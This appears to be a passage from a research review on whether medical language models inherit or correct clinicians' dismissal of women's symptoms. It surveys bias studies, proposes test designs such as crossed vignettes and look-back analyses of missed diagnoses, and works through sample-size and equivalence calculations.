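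The "twins" are another complication, because a model answering as a second-year student may imitate the mistakes it associates with students, and might answer differently when advising a doctor. The models may also have learned that the statements were false from discussions of the original experiment, which had been published eight years earlier.

Newer models have replaced both of these. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Each case had eight versions, for four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name that suggested them. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a significant difference after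 correction for the number of tests. On the clinicians' cases, the pain ratings almost always matched to within a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale.

Their results on opioids are less precise. Young and Matthews cite a study in which emergency departments gave opioids to 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores. In their own smaller study, of four models, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so a model could have repeated the hospitals' 11-point gap without the test detecting it. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient did. Depending on the model and its settings, the white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

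Young and Matthews' results are good evidence that these models rate the pain of different groups alike. But they did not have clinicians judge the same cases or ask the models about race and biology, so their results can't show how much of the clinicians' gap the models would remove.

### Single answers set against percentages

Kim, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, collected 19 vignettes that other researchers had used to test clinicians for bias. In May 2023 they gave these to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, varying the patient's sex, race or social class.

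On a question about blocked heart arteries, 40% of the physicians who read about a Black man thought the disease very likely, compared with 30% of those who read about a white man. One chatbot rated it likely for Black men, white men and white women, but unlikely for Black women and Hispanic men and women. In a case of lupus, an immune disease, 78% to 89% of rheumatologists made the diagnosis, with the highest rate for Black women. One chatbot diagnosed lupus in every patient. The other suggested rheumatoid arthritis for the white woman and gave no assessment of the Black woman.

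For severe acne, clinicians chose isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug, for 43% of men and 24% of women. Both chatbots also favored it more for men, recommending it first for them but not for women. The drug can cause severe birth defects, so some of the caution with women may be sound.

Kim and colleagues saved only each chatbot's first answer, so they compared a single yes or no with a percentage of clinicians. Suppose a chatbot ignores race and sex but says yes to a treatment at random half the time. Asked once about each of six patients, it would give all six the same answer in only about 3% of tests and would seem to treat some groups differently in the other 97%.

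One pair of the clinicians' figures is also doubtful. Kim and colleagues report that 114 of 220 clinicians recommended a clot-dissolving drug for a Black man and 106 of 220 for a white man. The counts add up to 220, and so do the numbers of physicians who saw the Black and the white patient in the question about blocked arteries. The figures may therefore show how one group of 220 split, rather than two separate rates.

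### Patients described as difficult

Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, compared ChatGPT with 265 Dutch residents who had taken part in five earlier experiments. All 42 vignettes were based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong.

Each experiment added something that might mislead a doctor. In two of them, the patient was disruptive, for example aggressive, distrustful or contemptuous. Another added details that pointed to the wrong disease. For instance, a patient with stomach cancer smoked, took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, so some residents diagnosed an ulcer. In the other two, the residents first read about a disease similar to the ones they then had to diagnose. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses with and without the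 misleading element.

| Misleading element | Residents, without | Residents, with | GPT-4, without | GPT-4, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting details at the start of the case | 54 | 39 | 58 | 25 |
| Distracting details at the end of the case | 54 | 44 | 58 | 34 |
| Disruptive patient, 2017 experiment with 63 residents | 64 | 54 | 67 | 50 |
| Disruptive patient, 2017 experiment with 74 residents | 51 | 41 | 63 | 50 |
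| Earlier look-alike cases | 55 | 39 | 75 | 75 |
| Wikipedia article on a look-alike disease | 70 | 56 | 50 | 50 |

When the patient was disruptive, the residents' accuracy fell by 10 points in each experiment, and GPT-4's fell by 17 and 13. GPT-3.5, an older model, lost accuracy in only one of them. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT took the behavior for a sign of disease. That can be reasonable, since some illnesses make people confused and aggressive, but here it led to wrong answers.

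These drops may come from very few patients. GPT-4 would score 67% and then 50% by diagnosing four and then three of six cases correctly. The researchers gave ChatGPT each vignette 50 times, but that didn't add any patients. The behavior was also unrelated to the patient's sex or race. It could still produce a gap between groups if clinicians describe some groups as difficult more often, just as they express doubt about some groups more often.

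The last two rows favor the model. Reading about a similar disease before the case misled the residents but had no effect on GPT-4, even when the researchers asked it to keep the earlier cases in mind. However, GPT-4 was as vulnerable as the residents to misleading information inside the case, which is where a colleague's doubts would appear.

### A model trained to copy triage decisions

Researchers can also estimate the clinicians' gap indirectly, by training a model to make the same decisions as clinicians and then running a swap test on it. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) did this with emergency records from Bordeaux, France, in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*. Their model agreed with the recorded triage levels about as well as human experts usually agree with one another. A second model then rewrote the records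 to make female patients male and male patients female.

When two records differed only in the patient's sex, the model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to rate the female version as less urgent than the reverse. In US hospital records, the difference was 2.2 points. The effect is small but consistent with dismissal of women. In the test by Lee, Shang and colleagues, three general-purpose models rated women as more urgent than men. Training such a model on a hospital's own triage decisions might therefore lead it to rate women as less urgent than men, but this is uncertain because the two tests used different models and patients.

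Rewriting the notes may have affected the ratings more than the patient's sex did. When the researchers changed the sex only in the text of the Bordeaux notes, and not in the separate field for sex, ratings shifted toward greater urgency by 10 to 12 points, whether the change was from male to female or the reverse. This shift was about ten times the effect they were trying to measure. Guerra-Adames and colleagues describe their results as a source of hypotheses and say their method does not involve observing what clinicians do at the bedside.

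### The case for models as a correction

Models have some advantages over clinicians. A model works the same way at any hour, while a surgeon woken at night may not think of a heart attack. A model also seems less likely to be misled by a similar case earlier in the day. *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making*, a literature review, cites research in which chatbots assessed patients without the gender and class biases that sometimes affect primary care physicians. The review also warns that a chatbot trained on biased data will repeat the bias.

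Models are also much easier to test. Young and Matthews gave models 56 cases in eight versions each, and no hospital could ask its doctors to work through them all. If a test finds a fault, the developer can try to fix it everywhere at once, while hospitals have no comparably quick way to change the habits of thousands of nurses. Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on records with the patient's sex removed, and the gap between women and men disappeared.

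That retraining removed the model's reaction to the patient's sex, but not any other mistakes it had learned from the nurses' decisions. A widely used model can also spread errors as easily as corrections. Young and Matthews point out that differences between clinicians make one clinician's bias easier to notice, whereas a model would have the same bias in every consultation.

### Patients who say a chatbot found their illness

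Some patients say a chatbot named an illness their doctors had missed, and such stories appeal to people who already feel dismissed. ThePrint's *Women are asking ChatGPT for health advice* (2026) describes women who turn to chatbots because doctors don't seem to listen. It cites a survey by Intimina, a company that makes women's health products, in which 53% of 1,000 British women aged 20 to 50 said they would use a free AI tool for medical advice.

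If later tests confirm an illness that a chatbot named and a doctor missed, the patient's account shows that a chatbot can correct a doctor. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the patients whose chatbot was wrong. If ChatGPT correctly named a missed illness for one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week, it would produce 300 such stories a week. If it wrongly reassured one in 10,000, it would mislead 30,000 people a week, and many of them would never find out.

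The chatbot may also have had an easier task than the doctors. By the time a patient asks it, the symptoms have often lasted longer and earlier tests have ruled out some diseases. A fair comparison would give the chatbot only what the first doctor knew. It would also count how many wrong diseases the chatbot suggested, because a long list will sometimes include the right one by luck.

Chatbots can also keep people away from doctors. In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, a survey of 2,460 adults, 1,525 had used AI for health advice, and 285 of those (about 19%) said they had put off or canceled care because of it. Some of them probably made the right choice, so the figure is not a count of missed illnesses.

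A model with good medical knowledge may still not help the person asking. In an Oxford study of nearly 1,300 people, reported by ThePrint, AI was no better than an ordinary internet search at identifying health problems.

### Physicians who could change their answers

A doctor who receives a correct answer from a model still has to act on it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. They randomly assigned each physician to see a white man or a Black woman, and both actors used the same script. The patient had felt tired and short of breath after a walk but didn't think it was "a big deal." The patient's father had had a heart attack in his early 60s.

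The physicians answered four questions about risk, urgency and treatment. After answering each one, they either saw advice from GPT-4 or asked it their own questions, and could then change their answer. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of four.

| Patient in the video | Before AI | After AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man (25 physicians) | 1.9 (47%) | 2.6 (65%) | 0.72 |
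| Black woman (25 physicians) | 2.5 (63%) | 3.2 (80%) | 0.70 |

Physicians' scores rose by about the same amount for both patients, so the gap between them barely changed, from 16 to 15 points. But the physicians had started out more accurate with the Black woman. An earlier experiment with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers, and that bias shrank when they saw the average answers of anonymous peers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their trial may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. The trial therefore had no gap against women or Black patients for the AI to correct, and it can show only that the AI's advice didn't create one.

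Physicians' scores rose equally for both patients after the AI advice, but they had started with more wrong answers for the white man (an average of 2.1 out of 4) than for the Black woman (1.5). They therefore corrected about a third of their mistakes for him and almost half for her. This difference could easily be due to chance, since each group had only one patient, four questions and 25 physicians. The patients differed in both race and sex, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Every physician received AI advice, so some of the gain may have come from having a second chance to answer.

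The question about urgency came closest to the decision that Barbara Collura's doctors got wrong. Initially, 12% of the physicians chose the correct answer, to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency room. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose to have the patient come back in a week. Much of the improvement came from this question. But when the researchers repeated the prompts on the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the physicians' most common mistake. A hospital that relied on the trial's result could have lost part of the benefit through a software update.

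Goh and colleagues cite another randomized trial of 50 physicians in which AI assistance did not significantly improve diagnosis, although the AI did better on its own.

### Corrections in working clinics

Few studies from real clinics report results separately by patients' sex or race. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies published from 2015 to November 2025 that tested AI triage with real primary care patients. They found four, all of software that follows fixed rules. Three recorded the patients' sex, but none checked whether the advice was equally accurate for women and men.

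*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) studied how an AI triage tool used in Yale emergency departments affected fairness between groups. Becker's Hospital Review presents the results as a success in *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025). But that page advertises a webinar, and three of the study's seven authors list the company Beckman Coulter Diagnostics among their affiliations, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

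The strongest trial of a language model in ordinary care took place at 16 clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without GPT-4o in their record system. The model processed what the officer typed and displayed its advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

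Reviewers rated notes more highly when the officer had the tool, with 74% higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis, but the patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was within the margin of error. The researchers counted missed diagnoses as failures, along with symptoms that brought the patient back.

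Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the tool's effect differed between women and men, or between day and night, as it might if the tool mainly helped tired officers. But treatment failed for only 196 of the 9,347 patients, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. They also had not planned to compare the sexes.

The researchers also had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. The experts judged 92% of its advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

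Clinicians also follow some harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated a similar tool in the same network of clinics in 2024, using 1,469 consultations. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the tool gave harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 59% of those cases. Almost a third of the harmful advice left out an important possible diagnosis. A later review found that no patients had been harmed.

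Neither Kenyan study established whether clinicians accept a correction as readily for a woman as for a man. Goh's physicians accepted corrections equally readily for their two patients, but they knew a researcher was watching.

In the imaginary cardiac unit, clinicians miss the heart attack in 30 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men. Suppose a model identifies every heart attack that the clinicians find, plus 20 of the 30 they miss in women and 10 of the 20 they miss in men. If the clinicians acted on every warning, they would miss 10 women and 10 men, and the gap would close. But if they acted on 80% of the extra warnings about men and only half of those about women, they would miss 12 men and 20 women. The gap would still be 8 points, even though the model tested alone would show no gap.

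## Test designs that can separate inheritance from correction

Suppose a hospital tests a model and finds that it misses 40% of heart attacks in women and 30% in men. The hospital has to know why before it can fix the gap. Retraining the model won't help if the gap comes from the notes it reads, and rewriting the notes won't help if the model learned in training to discount women's symptoms. There are four possible explanations, and more than one may be true:

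- Real differences in disease: heart attacks may be rarer in women, or harder to recognize from the usual symptoms and tests.
- Dismissal learned in training: the model may have absorbed clinicians' habit of giving women milder diagnoses.
- Dismissal picked up from the note: the model may treat women and men alike but read notes that doubt women more often or leave out more of their symptoms.
- Random variation: the gap might disappear with other patients, or in a second run on the same ones.

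The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* attributed 38% of the instances of bias that papers reported to how the data represented patients, and 19% to the labels that models learned from. These figures show how often researchers reported each source, not how much of any gap it caused. To measure that, researchers need tests in which the explanations predict different results, as in the table below.

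| Design | Real difference in disease | Dismissal learned in training | Dismissal picked up from the note | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Patients whom doctors missed | Model misses more ill women, but its risk estimates are right for both sexes | Model misses more ill women and puts their risk too low | Same as for training | Gap changes with a new set of patients |
| 2. Patient's words against clinician's note | Gap with either source | Gap with either source | Gap only with the note | No steady gap with either |
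| 3. Crossed vignettes | Gap closes when both sexes have the same stated risk | Gap remains at the same stated risk | A dismissive remark lowers urgency for both sexes | Gap no larger than between repeat runs |
| 4. Same model, different training | Gap remains after training on confirmed diagnoses | Gap shrinks after training on confirmed diagnoses | Gap remains while the model reads the same notes | Gap varies as much between copies trained alike |
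| 5. Randomized trial | Model helps both sexes, but some gap remains | Model helps men more | Model helps men more, mainly where notes express doubt | Difference in benefit is within the margin of error |

No single design separates all four explanations. A test on missed patients can show that a model underestimates women's risk, but not whether it learned to do so or followed the note. Comparing the note with the patient's own words can show which, but can't distinguish a learned bias from a real difference in disease. A hospital would therefore need at least two of the designs.

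### Patients whom doctors sent home

To test whether a model catches what clinicians missed, researchers can start with people admitted to a hospital with a stroke or heart attack and look back for a recent emergency visit that ended with a harmless diagnosis. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues did this for 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014). They classed 1.2% as probable missed strokes because an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis of headache or dizziness. Counting every earlier visit that ended with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke raised the figure to 12.7%.

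Women's odds of a probable missed stroke were about a third higher than men's. Compared with white patients, the odds were 18% higher for Black patients and about 30% higher for Asian and Hispanic patients. Age mattered more. Doctors had probably missed the stroke in 4% of patients aged 18 to 44, compared with 0.6% of those 75 or older.

Some of the earlier visits were probably coincidences. If all of them had been, and had resembled ordinary emergency visits, about 1,000 would have been for headache or dizziness, compared with the roughly 2,500 observed. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that headache and dizziness visits clustered in the few days before the stroke, whereas visits for back or abdominal pain were spread evenly across the month. Many of the headache and dizziness visits were therefore probably missed diagnoses. But harmless headaches and dizziness are more common in women,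 so coincidences could explain part of the difference between the sexes.

Newman-Toker's group later developed this approach into Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error, or SPADE. SPADE also has a look-forward version, which starts with everyone sent home with a symptom such as dizziness and counts how many soon have a stroke. Johns Hopkins provides a research tool with ready-made definitions for heart attack and stroke over 7 or 30 days.

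How a study defines a missed diagnosis can hide dismissal. In a retrospective study of heart attack patients in nine states, women made up 39% of those whom doctors had sent home too early and 40% of the others. However, the researchers counted only people sent home with a heart-related diagnosis, such as unexplained chest pain, so a woman whose doctor had written "anxiety" would not have counted as missed.

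To test a model, researchers would give it the record of each patient's first visit, without anything staff wrote later, and ask how urgent the case was and how likely a dangerous cause was. Asking the same questions about similar patients who went home and stayed well would give the false alarm rate. The test also needs patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly the first time, because the model may miss some of them.

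New clinicians should read the same records as the model. Among patients whom the original doctors missed, any second opinion will look like an improvement. If each case would fool half of all doctors, a second doctor would catch half of the patients the first one missed. A model that also caught half would be no better than a second doctor.

A model that catches the same share of missed patients in each group can still narrow the gap. In the imaginary cardiac unit, clinicians miss 30 heart attacks in women and 20 in men. If a model caught half of each and missed none that the clinicians had found, it would miss 15 in women and 10 in men, and the gap would fall from 10 points to 5.

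Comparing the model's risk estimates with patients' outcomes helps to tell dismissal from a real difference in disease. If the model gives 2,000 women and 2,000 men a 5% risk each, and 100 of each sex turn out to be ill, its estimates were right for both. If 100 men and 180 women turn out to be ill, it underestimated the women's risk.

This check fails if the outcome is a clinician's decision. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 9,346 emergency cases. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Its ratings still matched hospital admissions almost equally well for women and men. But doctors decide whom to admit, so if they wrongly sent women home, a model that rated those women as less urgent would appear correct.

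False alarms can help explain why a model misses more illness in one group. If it also raises more false alarms for that group, it is less accurate for them. If it raises fewer, it may require stronger evidence to flag disease in that group, or use a lower estimate of how common the disease is. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found more misses and fewer false alarms in AI that reads chest X-rays. Either dismissal or a sound base rate could produce this pattern, so the risk estimates are needed as well.

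### Who the look-back method leaves out

The look-back method counts a patient only if she returns, has the right test and gets the right diagnosis. It leaves out anyone who dies at home, recovers without treatment or is diagnosed with anxiety again. Unless the data cover several hospitals, it also leaves out patients who go to a different one. In regional data on missed bleeding around the brain, 37% of the misdiagnosed patients went to a different hospital for their return visit. Patients who felt disbelieved the first time may be especially likely to switch.

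These gaps in the data can make a biased model look fair. In the invented example below, doctors send home 100 women and 100 men who are having heart attacks. The model recognizes 70% of heart attacks with typical symptoms and 30% of those with less typical symptoms. Women with less typical symptoms rarely get a correct diagnosis when they return.

| | All women sent home | All men sent home | Women found later | Men found later |
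|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical symptoms | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Other symptoms | 60 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Share the model catches | 46% | 54% | 60% | 59% |

The researchers would see only the last two columns and conclude that the model worked equally well for both sexes. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* distinguishes this kind of sampling problem from measurement error and from prejudice in care. Here prejudice could cause the sampling problem, because the doctor at the second visit helps decide who enters the sample.

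Linking records across hospitals and to death registers would recover some of the missing patients. A stronger remedy would be to contact a random sample of everyone sent home and test those who still had symptoms. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* also describes electronic triggers, programs that search health records for warning signs such as an unexpected return visit.

Language models could help find cases. *Emergency Department Revisit Quality Review Screening* (2026) examined 99 pairs of diagnoses, one from an emergency visit and one from a return within 14 days. An algorithm that used a language model flagged pairs for possible review, and at least one clinician agreed with 83% to 100% of its choices. The raters saw only the diagnoses, so the patient's sex could not directly sway them. But agreement on the flagged pairs doesn't show how many missed illnesses the algorithm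 failed to flag.

### The closest existing test

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. The model starts with what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, orders tests one at a time and receives the patient's real results. Doctors often write a patient's history after they know the diagnosis, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each history to remove later findings.

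The test also included 1,887 patients whose triage record mentioned breathlessness, palpitations or weakness instead of chest pain. Without them, it would have favored textbook cases, and women are more likely than men to have less typical symptoms.

Ten models with downloadable weights missed the emergency in 24% to 45% of 139 patients with conditions such as heart attacks and blood clots in the lung. Four emergency physicians in China reviewed many of the same cases and missed 34% overall, with individual rates from 26% to 50%. The comparison is rough because the physicians read machine translations and each saw different patients.

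The test can't yet measure whether a model corrects dismissal, because it includes only patients the hospital admitted, not those doctors sent home. The main results also don't separate women from men, and 139 emergencies are too few to compare them reliably. Even if half were women, the margin of error on the difference in their miss rates would be about 15 percentage points.

A model in this evaluation also receives results only for the tests that doctors ordered. If they ordered fewer tests for women, a model that requested the right test would more often get no result for a woman. Its miss rate for women would then partly reflect the doctors' choices.

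### The patient's words and the clinician's note

*Understanding gender inequity in brain health outcomes* quotes a stroke patient, Ms. G, who told an ambulance worker that "it's like my brain is sending signals that my foot isn't responding to." By her account, this description never reached her nurses, who accused her of lying about her symptoms. A model that read only those nurses' notes would start from their disbelief, but her own words would give it a clear description of a possible stroke.

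Researchers could run this comparison on many patients. For each visit, they would give the model either the patient's own words, taken from a recording or a message, or the clinician's note. They would include the same test results and vital signs both times and score the answers against confirmed diagnoses. The results might look like this:

| What the model read | Women missed, of 100 | Men missed, of 100 | Gap, in points |
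|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own words | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Clinician's note | 32 | 22 | 10 |

In this example, the model inherited the whole gap from the note. Two more versions of the note could show whether its tone or its omissions caused the gap. One would replace doubtful phrases with neutral ones, and the other would restore the symptoms that the clinician left out. If a version closed the gap, whatever that version changed had caused it.

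Some of the doubts in a clinician's note are justified. These should prevent false alarms without causing many more missed cases, so the test also needs patients without the disease.

The patient's words are not a neutral source either. A recording contains answers only to the questions the clinician asked, and some patients play down their symptoms. If women did so more often, a gap between women and men could appear when the model is given the patients' own words and shrink when it is given the note, because a careful clinician had asked further questions. That would be evidence that the clinician corrected the problem before the model saw the case.

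### Crossing sex, a dismissive remark and the disease

An ordinary swap test changes only the patient's stated sex, so it can't show how sex combines with what an earlier clinician wrote. In a crossed test, researchers vary several things and try every combination. A case could describe a woman or a man, include or omit a line such as "seen last month, symptoms attributed to anxiety," and contain the signs of either a heart attack or a harmless cause, giving eight versions. The table shows invented results for the share of answers that recommend the emergency room.

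| | Heart attack, no remark | Heart attack, remark | Harmless cause, no remark | Harmless cause, remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Man | 80% | 70% | 20% | 15% |

Without the remark, the model treats both sexes alike, so a swap test would find nothing wrong. With it, the model misses 30 more heart attacks per 100 women and 10 more per 100 men. The remark also prevents some needless visits, but far fewer than the additional heart attacks the model misses in women. Researchers need the harmless cases to measure that trade-off.

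As in the experiment with surgeons, a gap between male and female patients could also reflect a real difference in how common the disease is, unless each case states the patient's risk or concerns a disease equally common in both sexes.

Wong's headache test shows why crossing age with other patient traits matters. The gaps were large at age 25 but absent at 65, so testing only older patients would have suggested equal treatment. Neither that test nor Huang and colleagues' test of stigmatizing notes used cases with confirmed correct answers.

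Writing good versions of the cases is harder than running them. Fifty cases in eight versions, with 30 runs each, come to only 12,000 answers, but a clinician has to check that each change to the symptoms points to a different disease. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make a small, plausible change to a medical exam question so that a different answer became correct. Models that could answer the questions could not always make such changes. Other software judged the results and no clinicians checked them, so the study is a reason for caution about letting models write the cases.

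### The same model with different training

Researchers can test whether training causes a gap by training copies of one model on different material. For example, they could train one copy further on clinical notes, leave another unchanged, and compare how often each misses illness in women and men. Zhang and colleagues compared SciBERT before and after further training, but that comparison covered only pronouns.

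A more revealing comparison would train two copies of a model on the same notes from patients' first visits, but with different answers. One would learn to predict the diagnosis the doctor recorded that day, and the other the diagnosis confirmed within the next month. If only the first copy missed more women than men, the recorded diagnoses would be the likely cause. Jeong and colleagues did something similar with blood tests and medical records, but not with language models.

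Training involves chance, so researchers need to train several copies of each version of a model. They also need to check the direction of changed answers as well as their number. In Guerra-Adames and colleagues' test of a model that had learned from triage nurses, changing the patient's sex altered the rating in 8% of French cases and 28% of US cases. Most of these changes canceled out, leaving only small net differences against women.

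The pattern also varied with whether the nurse and patient were the same sex, which is unlikely to be random and is consistent with a bias that came from the nurses' decisions. But training a copy of the model on correct urgency levels for comparison is difficult because triage has no agreed standard of correctness, as Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out. How ill patients later became could serve as a substitute, but it doesn't account for what the nurse could reasonably have known at the time.

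This design works only for models that outsiders can train. A hospital that buys access to a commercial chatbot would need the developer to run the comparison.

### A randomized trial in clinics

The designs above test the model alone or its effect on invented cases. Only a trial in clinics can show whether fewer women go home with a missed illness once clinicians have the model. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians or whole clinics to work with or without it and decide in advance how to compare women and men.

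Researchers comparing clinics with and without a model would also have to look for missed illness equally hard in both groups. A model that prompts more blood tests will lead clinicians to discover more heart attacks. If the trial counted only the heart attacks they found, the clinics with the model might appear to have sicker patients or worse results. Following up every patient the same way, with tests for those who still have symptoms, would avoid most of this problem.

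The model could also run in the comparison clinics, recording advice that clinicians there don't see. Researchers could then measure how accurate the advice was for each sex and how often clinicians who saw it changed a decision because of it. If the advice were equally good for both sexes but missed illness fell only among men, the clinicians' response would be the likely cause. The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o had too few bad outcomes for a useful comparison of women and men.

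### How many patients a test needs

Suppose that a model really does miss 40% of ill women and 30% of ill men. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, called 80% power. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists. The number of patients they need is roughly:

- Ill patients in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², based on the 5% significance level and 80% power. For miss rates of 40% and 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01, or about 350 women and 350 men. Detecting a gap between 35% and 30% would take about 1,370 of each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample.

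These figures count only people who have the disease. If 10% of patients have it, finding 350 ill women means enrolling 3,500. Missed patients are much rarer. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that 1.2% of stroke admissions followed a probable miss. At that rate, finding 350 missed women would mean searching the records of about 29,000 women admitted with a stroke. A single hospital would struggle to find that many, but the nine states they studied had 2,243 probable misses, about three times the total needed for both sexes.

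Comparing a model's gap with the clinicians' gap takes even more patients. In the imaginary cardiac unit, the clinicians' gap was 10 points and one model's was 4. If the clinicians and the model judged different patients, distinguishing those gaps would take about 1,550 ill patients of each sex for the clinicians and another 1,550 of each sex for the model. Having both judge the same patients would usually reduce the number, because some cases are easy or hard for everyone.

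A trial has to be larger because most patients never have an illness missed. Suppose that 1.2% of women with chest pain go home with a missed heart attack, and a model lowers this to 0.8%. If researchers assigned patients individually, detecting the improvement would take about 9,700 women with the model and 9,700 without it. Each group would be larger than the whole Kenyan trial. If men's rate stayed at 0.8% with or without the model, showing that the model helped women more than men would take about 17,500 patients of each sex in each group. Assigning whole clinics would require even more patients.

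### Why finding no gap does not prove equality

A test of 50 ill women and 50 ill men might find that a model misses 15 of each. The measured gap is zero, but the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Even if the model missed far more women than men, a test this small would often find no significant difference.

To show that two miss rates are close enough, researchers must choose the largest acceptable gap before running the test. They then check whether the whole range of plausible gaps, usually a 90% confidence interval, falls within that margin. The table applies a 5-point margin to invented results.

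| Measured gap, in points | 90% interval | Statistically significant? | Close enough to equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 to 15 | No | Can't tell |
| 1 | −2 to 4 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 7 to 17 | Yes | No |

If a model's true miss rate is 30% for both sexes, a study needs about 1,440 ill patients of each sex for an 80% chance of showing that the two rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. For a 10-point margin, it needs about 360 of each.

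A preset margin also keeps researchers from treating a tiny difference as a serious one. With more than 70,000 test records, Guerra-Adames and colleagues could measure the 1.1-point difference in Bordeaux to within 0.2 points. The difference was statistically clear, but they think the average shift in urgency was too small to matter to an individual patient. With a margin of 2 points, the Bordeaux result would pass, while the US result, with a range of 1.7 to 2.7, would neither pass nor clearly fail.

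The size of the margin depends on how much harm is acceptable. A 5-point margin allows up to five extra missed heart attacks for every 100 women who have one, and a hospital might reasonably refuse that. Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, because afterward they could pick one that fits.

Before running any model, Young and Matthews decided that changing the patient's sex should alter no more than 5% of urgency ratings. All five models exceeded that limit, with changes in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Removing the patient's name, age and sex cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% that changed when the researchers repeated the same question.

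But their limit applies to changes in both directions, so it doesn't measure a gap between women and men. Nemotron 3 Super changed its ratings most often, yet it rated the man as less urgent only slightly more often than the woman. A limit on changes can catch an unstable model, but researchers need a separate margin for the difference in miss rates.

### What existing toolkits include

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the larger collections of ready-made tests, with 4,619 questions in seven sets intended to draw out biased answers. Physicians and health equity experts rated answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2, and consumers rated some of them. The raters looked for six kinds of bias, including stereotypes, inaccurate information about some groups and a failure to challenge a prejudiced question.

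Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers to these questions and 3% of the answers to ordinary health questions. The ratings also depended on who gave them. On one mixed set of questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and equity experts in 22%. A miss rate based on confirmed diagnoses would depend much less on who the raters were.

The toolkit includes part of one of the five designs, a swap test with human judges. Raters compared the two answers to each of 323 pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity or circumstances. The test doesn't cross the patient's sex with a dismissive remark and a known disease, and it includes no patients whom doctors sent home. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not enough to show whether using a model leads to fairer health outcomes.

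Later toolkits mostly extend the swap test. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changes patients' pronouns in about 69,000 medical questions, according to Young and Matthews. They also describe DeVisE, which alters both personal details and vital signs in intensive care notes. It can therefore test whether a model responds to medical evidence as well as to the patient's sex, which brings it closer to a crossed test. Aljohani and colleagues report ratings that are too low separately from those that are too high, so their results can show whether an irrelevant detail pushes a model's ratings up or down.

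*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models on 96 women's health questions from experts. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. Such questions can reveal gaps in knowledge, but models will fail them more often than ordinary questions. The benchmark also has no matching questions about men, so it can't show that a model serves women worse than men.

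None of these toolkits tests a model on patients whose illness clinicians missed, or compares a patient's own words with the clinician's note. Wu and colleagues plan to release their chest pain test once the database's hosts have reviewed it. Researchers could adapt it by adding patients who went home and reporting the results by sex. The same Boston hospital's emergency records cover people sent home, including their later admissions there and many of their deaths, but do not show who later went to a different hospital.
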